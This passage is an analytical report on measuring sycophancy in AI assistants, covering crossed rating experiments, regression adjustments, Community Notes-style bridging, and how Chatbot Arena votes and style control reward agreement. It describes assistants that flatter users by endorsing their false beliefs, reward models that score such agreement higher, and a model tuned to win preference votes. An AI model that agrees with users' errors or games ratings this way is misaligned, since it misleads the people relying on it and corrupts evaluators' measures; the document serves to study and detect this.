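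Low sensitivity and a shifted threshold may also need different remedies. Pennycook and Rand link difficulty telling true news from fake to a lack of careful reasoning and relevant knowledge, and argue that partisanship explains less of it than people commonly assume. If users of an assistant are similar, helping them check answers should raise their sensitivity but might not change their preference for agreement.

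Ratings from ordinary use can make users look much more discerning than they are. Suppose the same users are right about 80 per cent of questions and talk to an assistant that makes mistakes but isn't sycophantic. Its correct answers will agree with them 80 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers only 20 per cent. They will trust 84 per cent of the correct answers and 38 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.30. Much of that d′ comes from what they already knew. On the questions they got wrong, where they needed help, they would trust only 60 per cent of the correct answers but 70 per cent of the wrong ones.

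A crossed experiment needs many ratings to measure sensitivity well. With 100 independent ratings in each of the four cells, the 95 per cent margin of error on the shift in threshold would be about ±0.28, small compared with a shift of 1.04. The margin on the difference between the two sensitivities would be about ±0.55. An evaluator with 400 ratings could therefore be confident that agreement had moved the threshold, but not that sensitivity had stayed the same.

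### Studies that compare trust with accuracy or results

Some experiments have compared users' opinions of an assistant with the quality of its answers or how much it helped. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used one chatbot for the first program and the other for the second. Both chatbots received a hidden note about the student's misconceptions, but only one was instructed to be sycophantic. The two were about equally accurate on test questions that contained no misconception.

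The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, with 0 per cent meaning no improvement and 100 per cent meaning it did as well as a version with all four errors fixed. Students averaged 49 per cent with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one. Yet their ratings of the two for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice the sycophancy. They did think the less sycophantic chatbot had given them more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it. Some seem to have blamed themselves for the difference, including one who thought the work with the sycophantic chatbot had gone worse because they had asked uninformed questions.

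Bo and colleagues did not vary agreement and accuracy separately. When a student was wrong, one chatbot tended to agree and be wrong, while the other disagreed and was right. Neither was meant to contradict students who were right. Comparing the chatbots is therefore closest to comparing A and B, which measures the agreement effect minus the accuracy effect. Similar ratings could mean that the two effects cancelled out or that both were small. The study also had only enough participants to detect a medium-sized difference (about 0.6 standard deviations).

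One student reacted much like the tenant. This student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the program probably wasn't overfitting (fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data). The chatbot correctly replied that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low for reliability, still believing it had been wrong.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) varied the quality of answers but not whether the answers agreed with the user. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 questions and asked which answer in each pair they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant documents, while the weaker one covered only part of the topic or relied only on what the model learned in training. Workers then saw each pair again with an explanation of where each answer came from or what it left out.

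Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They could also trust both answers equally, so the other 216 comparisons without explanations may include ties. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because workers could simply read in the explanations that the weaker answer had no traceable source. Six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

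Agreement may still have affected the choices. Some workers said they had relied on what they already knew. One was sure the first answer was correct and distrusted the second because it couldn't be verified. But the researchers didn't measure what workers knew or believed beforehand. Asking workers for their own answer first would have shown how often they trusted the answer they agreed with, though agreement still wouldn't have been randomly assigned.

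Naveed and Fain's policy discussions had no correct answers to compare with trust, but their second experiment measured how much people's writing improved. Each of 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four personas. A model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had given the feedback. Average gains ranged from 0.24 points with the strongly agreeable persona to 0.34 with the accuracy-first one, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between personas. The task may have been too easy to show whether frank feedback helps.

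Naveed and Fain also cite *Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), which concerns AI-assisted decisions. They list it among the evidence that more agreement doesn't always increase trust or improve results, and that the effects of agreement depend on the task and on how the assistant expresses it.

Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment varied agreement and accuracy separately, but its simulated advisers judged boxes of dots. Evaluators could use the same method with written answers to ordinary questions.

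### Wishes and prior beliefs

Even a well-run crossed experiment can't show why users prefer agreement. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise this objection to a common kind of political experiment. Researchers give everyone the same description of a study except for its result, which suits some people's politics and, for others, is the opposite. If people rate the study higher when they like its result, researchers often infer that people believe what they want to.

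But switching the result also changes how well it fits what people already believed, which can reasonably affect their ratings even if they have no political preference. The experiment therefore can't show that people's wishes caused the difference. Similarly, the tenant may trust A because he wants his money back or because he thinks he has read the lease correctly.

Most evaluators can set this objection aside because they don't need to know why agreement raises trust. The extra trust counts towards the agreement effect whether it comes from wishes, prior beliefs or both. An evaluator who knows that A was wrong and B was right also knows that the extra trust in A was misplaced. But she shouldn't describe the agreement effect as a measure of vanity or irrationality. She chose correct and wrong answers at random, so agreement in her experiment isn't evidence of accuracy, but users may reasonably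 expect it to be, as it often is elsewhere.

The reason matters when someone wants to reduce the effect. A tenant with a mistaken belief might change his mind if he saw clause 14, while one who badly wants the money might look for a way around it. The confidence ratings that users gave at the start can give evaluators some idea of which is more common. A user who is only 55 per cent sure of his answer has little reason to distrust an assistant just for disagreeing, so if the agreement effect is as large for unsure users as for confident ones, prior beliefs probably don't explain all of it.

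A stronger test would randomly assign which answer people want to be true. Participants could read a lease and estimate the chance that the tenant is entitled to the deposit. A coin toss would then make each of them the tenant or the landlord, with a small payment if their side turned out to be right. Because the toss comes after the estimate, the two groups would hold the same beliefs on average when they learned their roles. Any extra trust in answers that favoured their own side would come from what they had to gain.

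### Asking raters to imagine the opposite answer

Evaluators can also put the counterfactual question to raters directly. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in two experiments in *Considering the opposite*. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluated research on whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Imagining the opposite result reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. The same advantage appeared in the second experiment, in which people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

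A related method has reduced *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the number affected experts less if they first listed arguments against it.

For the tenant, the question could be: "Suppose the assistant had read your lease just as carefully and told you that the landlord could keep the deposit. Would you have trusted it as much?" This question is easy to add to a questionnaire, and it can be used even when the evaluator doesn't know the right answer. However, the tenant has to predict his reaction to bad news, and he may say yes because that sounds fair. Or he may overcorrect and lower his rating of an assistant that agreed with him for good reasons.

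A crossed experiment could test whether the question helps. A random half of the users would consider the opposite answer before rating their trust. If the question works, the agreement effect should shrink without reducing the accuracy effect. In the example above, users would trust the perfect assistant more than the sycophant if the agreement effect fell from 35 points to 15 and the accuracy effect stayed at 25.

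### Questions without settled answers

Many questions people ask an assistant have no correct answer. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 44 studied models giving in to users' factual or logical errors, while 30 studied open agreement with opinions and other debatable views (a paper could do both). They point out that definitions of sycophancy based on a correct answer don't work for questions that lack one.

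Some questions will have a known answer only later. If the tenant asks how long the court will take, the evaluator can record the tenant's trust today and score the assistant's estimate for accuracy when the case ends. The same approach works for forecasts of prices or elections, though it is slow.

For moral and personal questions, evaluators can vary care instead of accuracy. Suppose a woman says she is inclined not to forgive her sister and asks whether she should. The evaluator could prepare four replies that differ in whether they support her inclination and whether they consider her sister's side of the quarrel. Users' trust ratings would show whether they trust a careful reply that opposes them more than a careless one that supports them. People on both sides of such disputes should judge beforehand which replies are careful, because otherwise that judgment could depend on the evaluator's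 own opinion.

Evaluators should also separate open agreement from failure to object, because a design that counts only explicit agreement would treat an assistant that never objects as neutral. Ryu, Kim and colleagues made this distinction in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, where 31 people discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI. One form of sycophancy preserved the user's self-image by agreeing and another by not challenging them, with a neutral assistant as the comparison.

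Another approach is to check whether an assistant tells both sides of a dispute what they want to hear. Naveed and Fain gave their personas 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one conflict from opposite points of view. The strongly agreeable persona cleared both narrators of blame in 63 per cent of pairs, the default in 25 per cent and the accuracy-first persona in 19 per cent. Clearing both isn't always a mistake, because sometimes neither person is at fault. But an assistant that blames the other person in both versions has contradicted itself, and an evaluator can tell that without deciding who was right. If users trust such assistants as much as others, user ratings are a poor guide to an assistant's fairness.

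A mathematical approach compares the assistant with an ideal reasoner. In *BASIL* (2025), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues argue that a model may be acting rationally when it changes its answer after hearing a user's view, because the user may have supplied real evidence. Ye and colleagues report that Atwell's team defines sycophancy as movement towards the user's position beyond what Bayes's rule would justify.

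Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a vague clause favours tenants at 40 per cent. A tenant then says it does, and people like him are right about such clauses 60 per cent of the time. His opinion should multiply the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises the probability to 50 per cent. If the assistant moves to 80 per cent, 30 of the 40 points are excess. The calculation needs a figure for how reliable the user's opinion is, and Ye and colleagues note that the method raises the question of what sets the rational baseline. Past court decisions could supply that reliability figure for a lease clause, but there is no comparable record for the quarrel between the sisters.

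## Adjusting ratings for agreement statistically

A crossed experiment needs new raters and specially prepared answers. Developers usually have many ordinary ratings already and may prefer to adjust those for agreement. The standard tool is regression, which estimates how much ratings rise with one feature of an answer, such as agreement, when other features stay the same. The analyst then subtracts what each assistant gained from that feature, much as style control does for length and formatting.

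### An accurate assistant and an echo

Suppose users ask yes/no questions, give their own answers first, and are right 70 per cent of the time. An *independent* assistant ignores their answers and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the user is right. It agrees with users 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of the time, by the earlier formula. A second assistant, the *echo*, repeats the user's answer, so it always agrees and is right 70 per cent of the time.

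Now suppose every rating is 3, plus 1 if the answer agrees with the user, plus 1 if it is correct. The averages are:

independent assistant: 3 + 0.66 + 0.90 = 4.56

echo: 3 + 1.00 + 0.70 = 4.70

The echo wins, although it is less accurate. Without the agreement term, the independent assistant leads by 3.9 to 3.7.

The echo's whole lead comes from questions that users get right. It never makes a mistake on these, while the independent assistant makes one in ten, so they average 5.0 and 4.8. On questions that users get wrong, both assistants average 4.0, so the ratings don't reflect the fact that the echo got every one of these wrong. The echo gets a point each time for agreeing, and the independent assistant gets a point for being correct nine times out of ten and for agreeing the other time.

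### Why the obvious regression takes too much

In practice, an analyst doesn't know that agreement adds exactly one point to a rating, so she has to estimate the effect. She can't use the echo's ratings, because the echo never disagrees. Instead, she regresses the independent assistant's ratings on agreement alone, which means comparing its average rating when it agrees with its average when it disagrees.

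When the assistant agrees with the user, it is right 95.5 per cent of the time (0.63/0.66), so its average rating is 4.95. When it disagrees, it is right 79.4 per cent of the time (0.27/0.34), so its average rating is 3.79. The estimated effect of agreement is the difference, 1.16. Of this, 0.16 is due to accuracy, because the assistant is right more often when it agrees.

If she subtracts 1.16 points for each agreement, the scores fall to 3.79 and 3.54. The ranking is correct, but the independent assistant loses 0.11 points that it earned by being right, and the echo loses 0.16.

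The error depends on how much users know, and the adjustment is least fair when they are experts. If users were right half the time, the estimate would be exactly 1, because agreement would be unrelated to accuracy. If they were right 90 per cent of the time, it would be 1.49. Among such users, an assistant with 90 per cent accuracy should be rated 0.10 points higher than one with 80 per cent accuracy, but subtracting 1.49 for each agreement would shrink the difference to 0.06.

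An analyst who has an answer key can avoid this by including correctness in the regression. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did something similar without a key. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. With the other features held constant, raters tended to prefer truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

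GPT-4's truthfulness labels must have contained mistakes, which bring back part of the original problem. If the analyst in the example had an unreliable answer key, her estimate for agreement would fall between 1 and 1.16. An unreliable measure of agreement, such as a single questionnaire item, also causes errors.

### What "controlling for agreement" estimates

The analyst wants to estimate a *controlled direct effect*, which *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020) defines as the average effect of switching from one treatment to another while holding a second variable, which the treatment may influence, at a given level. Here the treatment is the assistant and the second variable is agreement, so the effect is how much the ratings would differ if both assistants agreed equally often. In the example, that difference is 0.2 points in favour of the independent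 assistant. The original averages measure which assistant users liked more, and they correctly show the echo ahead by 0.14.

Comparing only the answers that agreed gives averages of 4.95 and 4.70, a gap of 0.25 instead of the controlled effect of 0.2. The two groups of users are no longer alike, because 95.5 per cent of those the independent assistant agreed with were right, compared with 70 per cent of those the echo agreed with. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, advises against controlling for variables that the treatment can change, except when estimating direct effects of this kind. Even then, the analyst has to account for correctness, because it influences both agreement and the rating.

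As in a crossed experiment, agreement on a yes/no question can change while accuracy stays the same only if the user's opinion changes. The controlled effect therefore describes how different users would rate the same answers. An evaluator could find this out directly by showing the answers to other people.

### Removing only unwarranted agreement

The analyst can instead keep the credit for endorsing sound claims and subtract a point only when an assistant endorses an unsound one. The independent assistant endorses an unsound claim in 3 per cent of its answers and the echo in 30 per cent.

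| | Independent assistant | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as collected | 4.56 | 4.70 |
| All agreement removed, at its true value of 1 | 3.90 | 3.70 |
| All agreement removed, at the estimated 1.16 | 3.79 | 3.54 |
| Only unwarranted agreement removed | 4.53 | 4.40 |

The independent assistant now leads by 0.13 points and loses almost nothing for agreeing with users who were right. The echo still gets a full point for each correct claim it repeated, though it would have repeated the claim even if it were wrong. Giving equal weight to questions that users get right and wrong, as suggested earlier, reduces the echo's advantage and widens the independent assistant's lead to 0.35.

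Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose the same kind of correction for training. Developers often train a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty from that score only when an answer agrees with a user's false stance. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. They haven't tested the penalty, but their experiments suggest it is needed. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts in which the user had a false belief or wrongly challenged an answer, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to those that corrected them.

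Data from real raters also suggest that a single deduction for all agreement would be too crude. The paid raters whose choices Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined preferred the more agreeable answer about 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

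The gaps behind these averages vary widely by type of claim. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing was usually right, and 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where it was not. In Community Alignment, the gap for those invalid claims was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Applying the average gap everywhere would overcorrect in some cases and undercorrect in others.

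### Deciding whether the user was right

Adjusting for unwarranted agreement requires a judge, human or machine, to say which of the users' claims were sound. In the example, a judge who misses some of the unsound claims will deduct too little from the echo's rating. The judge has to recognise at least 52 per cent of the unsound claims for the independent assistant to rank above the echo again. A judge who shares the users' misconceptions will miss the claims that the adjustment is meant to catch. A judge who calls sound claims unsound will penalise assistants for warranted agreement.

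Automated graders seem more prone to the second kind of mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader flagged all 131 answers that a majority of human raters considered inappropriate agreement, but also 24 of the 168 that they considered acceptable. The share of answers flagged also depends a good deal on the grader. Three models graded the same 28,402 answers and flagged 42, 32 and 31 per cent of them. Whichever model's grades were used, raters preferred the more agreeable answers in every dataset, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

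People don't always agree about correctness, even on factual questions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators marked a few dozen answers to maths and medical questions as correct, incorrect or erroneous. On average, two annotators gave the same mark 78 per cent of the time. A model judge matched the majority 83 per cent of the time. When it differed, it almost always marked an answer incorrect when the majority had marked it correct.

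The judge must also decide whether the assistant agreed at all. Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Sympathy can also be mistaken for agreement. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is angry that a coworker missed a deadline and thinks it was deliberate. An assistant can acknowledge the anger without accepting the accusation, so *FIGS* scores the two separately. If the user later produces a message in which the coworker admits it was deliberate, *FIGS* counts continued refusal to agree as a failure. The judge therefore needs to know what evidence the user had provided before the response being judged.

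An evaluator can correct some of the judge's errors by having experts check a random sample. Suppose the judge flags unwarranted agreement in 40 per cent of the echo's answers, but the sample shows that this is ten percentage points too high. The evaluator would then use 30 per cent. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar but more elaborate correction for leaderboards, which combines a model's predictions of people's preferences with a limited number of real ones. The paper doesn't discuss agreement, but the same principle should apply.

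Another option is to test the assistant again without deciding who was right. *BASIL* compares how far a model's stated beliefs move when a prompt attributes an opinion to the user with how far they move when it attributes the same opinion to a third party. Any extra movement towards the user's opinion is a sign of deference, unless there is reason to think the user is better informed than the third party.

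### The bridging method

For disputes that nobody can settle, an analyst can look for answers that appeal to people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), works this way. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. At first, a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large political camp could get its own notes published. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as follows:

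rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Each viewpoint is a single number, positive on one side and negative on the other, so the last term raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The program has no data on anyone's politics and estimates all the numbers from the ratings, by finding the values that best reproduce those ratings.

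The program also penalizes large values, scores five times as heavily as viewpoints, so it uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, a note that divides the two sides therefore gets a large viewpoint and a small score, while one that both sides like gets a high score and a viewpoint near zero. X publishes notes that score at least 0.40. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the current system has several additional checks but still represents a viewpoint with one number.

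Suppose one camp gives an item an average rating of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, and the first camp casts 80 per cent of the ratings. The plain average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the penalties, set the overall mean and everyone's leniency to zero, and put the camps' viewpoints at +1 and −1. Then:

score + item's viewpoint = 0.9

score − item's viewpoint = 0.3

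The item's score is 0.6 and its viewpoint is 0.3. An item that both camps rated 0.7 would have a lower plain average (0.70 versus 0.78) but a higher score (0.7 versus 0.6).

This result depends on the neutral point being midway between the camps. If it were at the average rater's position instead, the larger camp would be at +0.4 and the smaller at −1.6, and the item would score 0.78 again. Evaluators who use the method should check where the neutral point falls, or recruit equal numbers from each side.

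### Evidence from Community Notes

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested bridging in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen under the 84 per cent rule, the reduction was 22 per cent, the same as for all the notes tested. Bridging also chose notes that people found more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. But the researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the figures for the algorithm they chose are probably somewhat inflated. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26 per cent, but the researchers did not compare it with the 84 per cent rule.

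*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after X switched to bridging in February 2022. Afterwards, contributors' estimated viewpoints divided less sharply into two camps. The share of interactions between contributors that were negative rose from 32 to 39 per cent, but these depended less on which camp the contributors belonged to. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes and scored the later ones higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), though the difference was not significant (p = 0.155). The new rule also left more notes without a verdict. The study had no control group and the pool of contributors was growing, so bridging may not have caused all of these changes.

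There is reasonable evidence that bridging reduces the influence of a partisan majority, but less evidence that it selects more accurate notes than other methods would. It also doesn't correct mistakes that both camps make. If tenants and landlords all wrongly believe that clauses like clause 14 are illegal, an answer that repeats this belief will get a high score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for their ideology. A rater who has read the lease therefore has no more influence than one who hasn't.

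### Why a flatterer looks impartial

Like the restraint on slanted newspapers described earlier, bridging depends on both sides seeing the same text, and an assistant's users don't.

Suppose tenants and landlords bring their disputes to two assistants, and each side is right half the time. One assistant is honest and always correct, and the other always sides with the asker. A reply's average rating is 0.4, plus 0.3 if it takes the rater's side, plus 0.2 if it is correct. The honest assistant takes the asker's side half the time, so both groups give it an average of 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.75. The other assistant is correct half the time, so both groups give it an average of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.80.

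If the analyst treats each assistant as an item, both get a viewpoint of zero, and the flatterer gets the higher score. Bridging doesn't remove the flatterer's advantage because it corrects only for a preference for one side of a dispute. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias behind sycophancy as a preference for whichever stance the user expresses, which can be equally strong on both sides.

The method can work if the items are individual replies and both camps rate every one. Take B's reply to the original tenant, which correctly says that the landlord can keep the deposit. Tenants would give it 0.6 and landlords 0.9, for a score of 0.75. A's reply, which wrongly says that the deposit is the tenant's, would get 0.7 from tenants and 0.4 from landlords, a score of 0.55. Averaged over all their replies, the assistants compare like this:

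| | Honest assistant | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Askers rate the replies they received | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Both camps rate the same fixed replies | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Each reply now pleases one group of raters and displeases the other, so siding with the asker no longer gives the flattering assistant an advantage. The remaining gap of 0.10 comes entirely from accuracy. If raters couldn't tell which replies were correct, the two assistants would score the same.

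*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used bridging in such a setting to find statements that appealed to both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Ordinary chat ratings don't suit bridging, because usually only the person who asked sees the reply. An evaluator could reuse the old replies but would need to collect new ratings from other people. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having other people rate the replies would also make training data less sycophantic, because people who rate answers to their own questions may favour the one that matches their own mistake. They haven't tested this. The earlier precautions for third-party raters, such as hiding the asker's opinion, would still apply.

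Evaluators can also use ratings of fixed replies to measure sycophancy, by checking whether each reply's viewpoint leans towards the asker. In the example, the flatterer's replies always lean towards the asker by 0.15. The honest assistant's replies lean towards the asker half the time and away half the time, so their average lean is zero. If askers were right 70 per cent of the time, that average would be 0.06, because the honest assistant would more often have good reason to agree.

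## What arena votes measure and how leaderboards could change

Arena's votes come from the people who wrote the prompts, so they have the same limitation as ordinary chat ratings. If the tenant voted for A on Arena, his vote would count the same as votes from people whose leases A had read correctly.

### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each assistant gets one number for its strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the gap between their numbers. On the usual scale, which comes from chess ratings, the formula is:

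P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two assistants with equal scores each win half the votes. An assistant that is 100 points ahead wins 64 per cent, and one that is 200 points ahead wins 76 per cent. Arena calculates the scores that make the actual votes most probable, so it can rank assistants that have never been compared directly. If X wins 64 per cent of its votes against Y, and Y wins 64 per cent against Z, then X should be about 200 points ahead of Z.

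Because each assistant has only one score, anything that wins votes raises it. Assistant A could gain the same 20 points by reading leases better or by siding with tenants more often.

Some votes have little to do with quality. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. More than a thousand of the prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner for 79 per cent of these. Many of these choices were probably close to random. Random votes pull all the scores closer together without favouring any assistant, whereas a preference for agreement consistently favours the same ones.

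Arena publishes each assistant's score with a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank the assistant could have, given the uncertainty in all the scores. The spread accounts for chance but not for bias, so if voters favour answers that agree with them, more votes will narrow the spread around a rank that agreement has raised.

### What voters and models can still see

Voters can still see which reply takes the tenant's side when the models' names are hidden, and a model's company may still influence their votes. Since March 2026, Arena has turned one in ten ordinary chats into a blind comparison between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model had an advantage in these comparisons if it came from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. The reply on the left also had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias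 to its calculation.

Users may have got used to one company's style, but a comparison in the middle of a chat also gives both models more to agree with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an earlier conversation with personal details raised unwarranted agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points, even when the details belonged to a different invented user.

### Controlling for length and tone

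Arena's method of style control is to add features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the first version:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β is an assistant's strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much voters care about that difference. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. Multiplying β by about 174 converts it to points on the scale above.

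For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) give a z of only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. If γ were 0.6, the 40-token answer would beat an equally good 20-token one 55 per cent of the time. The calculation attributes those extra wins to length, so they don't raise the assistant's strength.

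The first version also controlled for headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

In April 2025, Arena added emojis and tone. A language model sorted each assistant's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking once the calculation included these features, while Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental Maverick was no ordinary release. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to optimise for human preference. (Private testing of several variants before release can also distort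 rankings, but that is a different flaw.)

A win rate of 64 per cent corresponds to a 100-point lead, but cheerfulness may not account for all of it. Arena points out that its analysis is observational and that cheerful answers may also be better in other ways. Nobody randomly varied the tone of the same answer to isolate the effect of cheerfulness.

Controlling for tone also doesn't remove the effect of agreement. Arena told the language model to ignore the user's messages, so its labels couldn't reflect whether a reply agreed with the user. Suppose a tenant wrongly claims that the landlord must return the deposit. The reply "What a great question! Sadly, clause 14 lets your landlord keep the deposit" would probably be labeled positive, and "Correct. The deposit is yours" neutral. Controlling for tone would then lower the score of the assistant that gave the first reply, which is the accurate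 one.

### What Arena corrects for now

In its post on tone, Arena said it would soon add the correction to every category of the leaderboard. Arena's changelog has no entry about tone or agreement from August 2025 to October 2026. This is only weak evidence that Arena corrects for neither, because the changelog also omits the factuality ranking that Arena introduced in July 2026. Scale AI's rival leaderboard corrects only for length, formatting and loading time, although its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) mentions tone as a possible influence on voters.

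The factuality ranking, which readers have to switch on, is the closest thing Arena has to a correction for unwarranted agreement. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), it combines people's votes with the correctness of each answer's claims, judged against credible online sources. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and preference, so a high score from voters is poor evidence that an assistant gets its facts right.

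A sycophantic assistant could still do well on factuality, because the fact that settles the tenant's case is in his lease and not on the internet. Assistant A could also write three true paragraphs about deposit law and leave out clause 14. Arena notes that refusing to give an informative answer counts as perfectly factual, though voters dislike such answers.

Two other additions don't measure agreement. The Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by AI agents. AutoEvals has ranked models since July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. If voters favour agreement, those reward models will probably score it higher too, without anyone casting a new vote.

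### How often voters prefer the more agreeable answer

The best evidence about agreement in arena votes comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who sampled up to 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, as the site was then called. They kept the 12,759 in which the user made at least one claim. An automated grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4 per cent of votes, less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, and equally agreeable in 51.8 per cent.

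When the answers differed, voters chose the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time (28.4/48.2). In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a rating gap of about 63 points within those pairs.

The effect on a whole leaderboard would be much smaller. Suppose two assistants are equally good, but one is always more agreeable when their answers differ. On prompts that contain a claim, it would win 59 per cent of the votes where the answers differ and half of the others, or about 54 per cent overall, which is a lead of 30 points. If only a quarter of prompts contain a claim, the lead falls to about 7 points.

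Seven points can still matter where scores are close. On Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, which uses the same scale, the third to sixth models were within 10 points of one another, and the first was 19 points ahead of the second. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that removing a carefully chosen 0.003 per cent of votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

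The prompts matter as well. Jung and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of Arena's prompts were about programming, where users may have little to be agreed with about. On a site that people used mainly for personal advice, agreement would probably affect the ranking more. The gaps in the Arena votes depend heavily on the user's claim and on how open the user seemed to disagreement:

| User's claim | Preferred answer more agreeable, minus less agreeable (percentage points) |
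|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 |
| Disputed, about facts | +7.8 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +19.6 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 |
| Valid, user closed to disagreement | +21.8 |
| Valid, user open to disagreement | +13.4 |
| Invalid, user open to disagreement | −3.5 |

The last row is encouraging, because voters who had invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when they were wrong. The figure for invalid moral claims is less certain than it looks, because arena conversations contained 2.5 claims on average and the researchers classified each conversation by its worst claim. Some of that gap may therefore come from agreement with sounder claims in the same message.

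Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted answers that agreed when they shouldn't have. Only the preferred answer did this in 10.9 per cent of votes, and only the other answer did in 8.8 per cent, so when just one answer wrongly agreed, voters chose it 55 per cent of the time. When just one answer wrongly contradicted a valid claim, voters chose it only 26 per cent of the time. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

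These figures depend on automated graders that often disagree. When two graders compared the same pair of answers, they picked the same one as more agreeable, or both called it a tie, 54 to 61 per cent of the time. Random grading errors would usually make the gap look smaller than it is. The gap in Arena votes ranged from 8.6 to 10.2 points across three graders.

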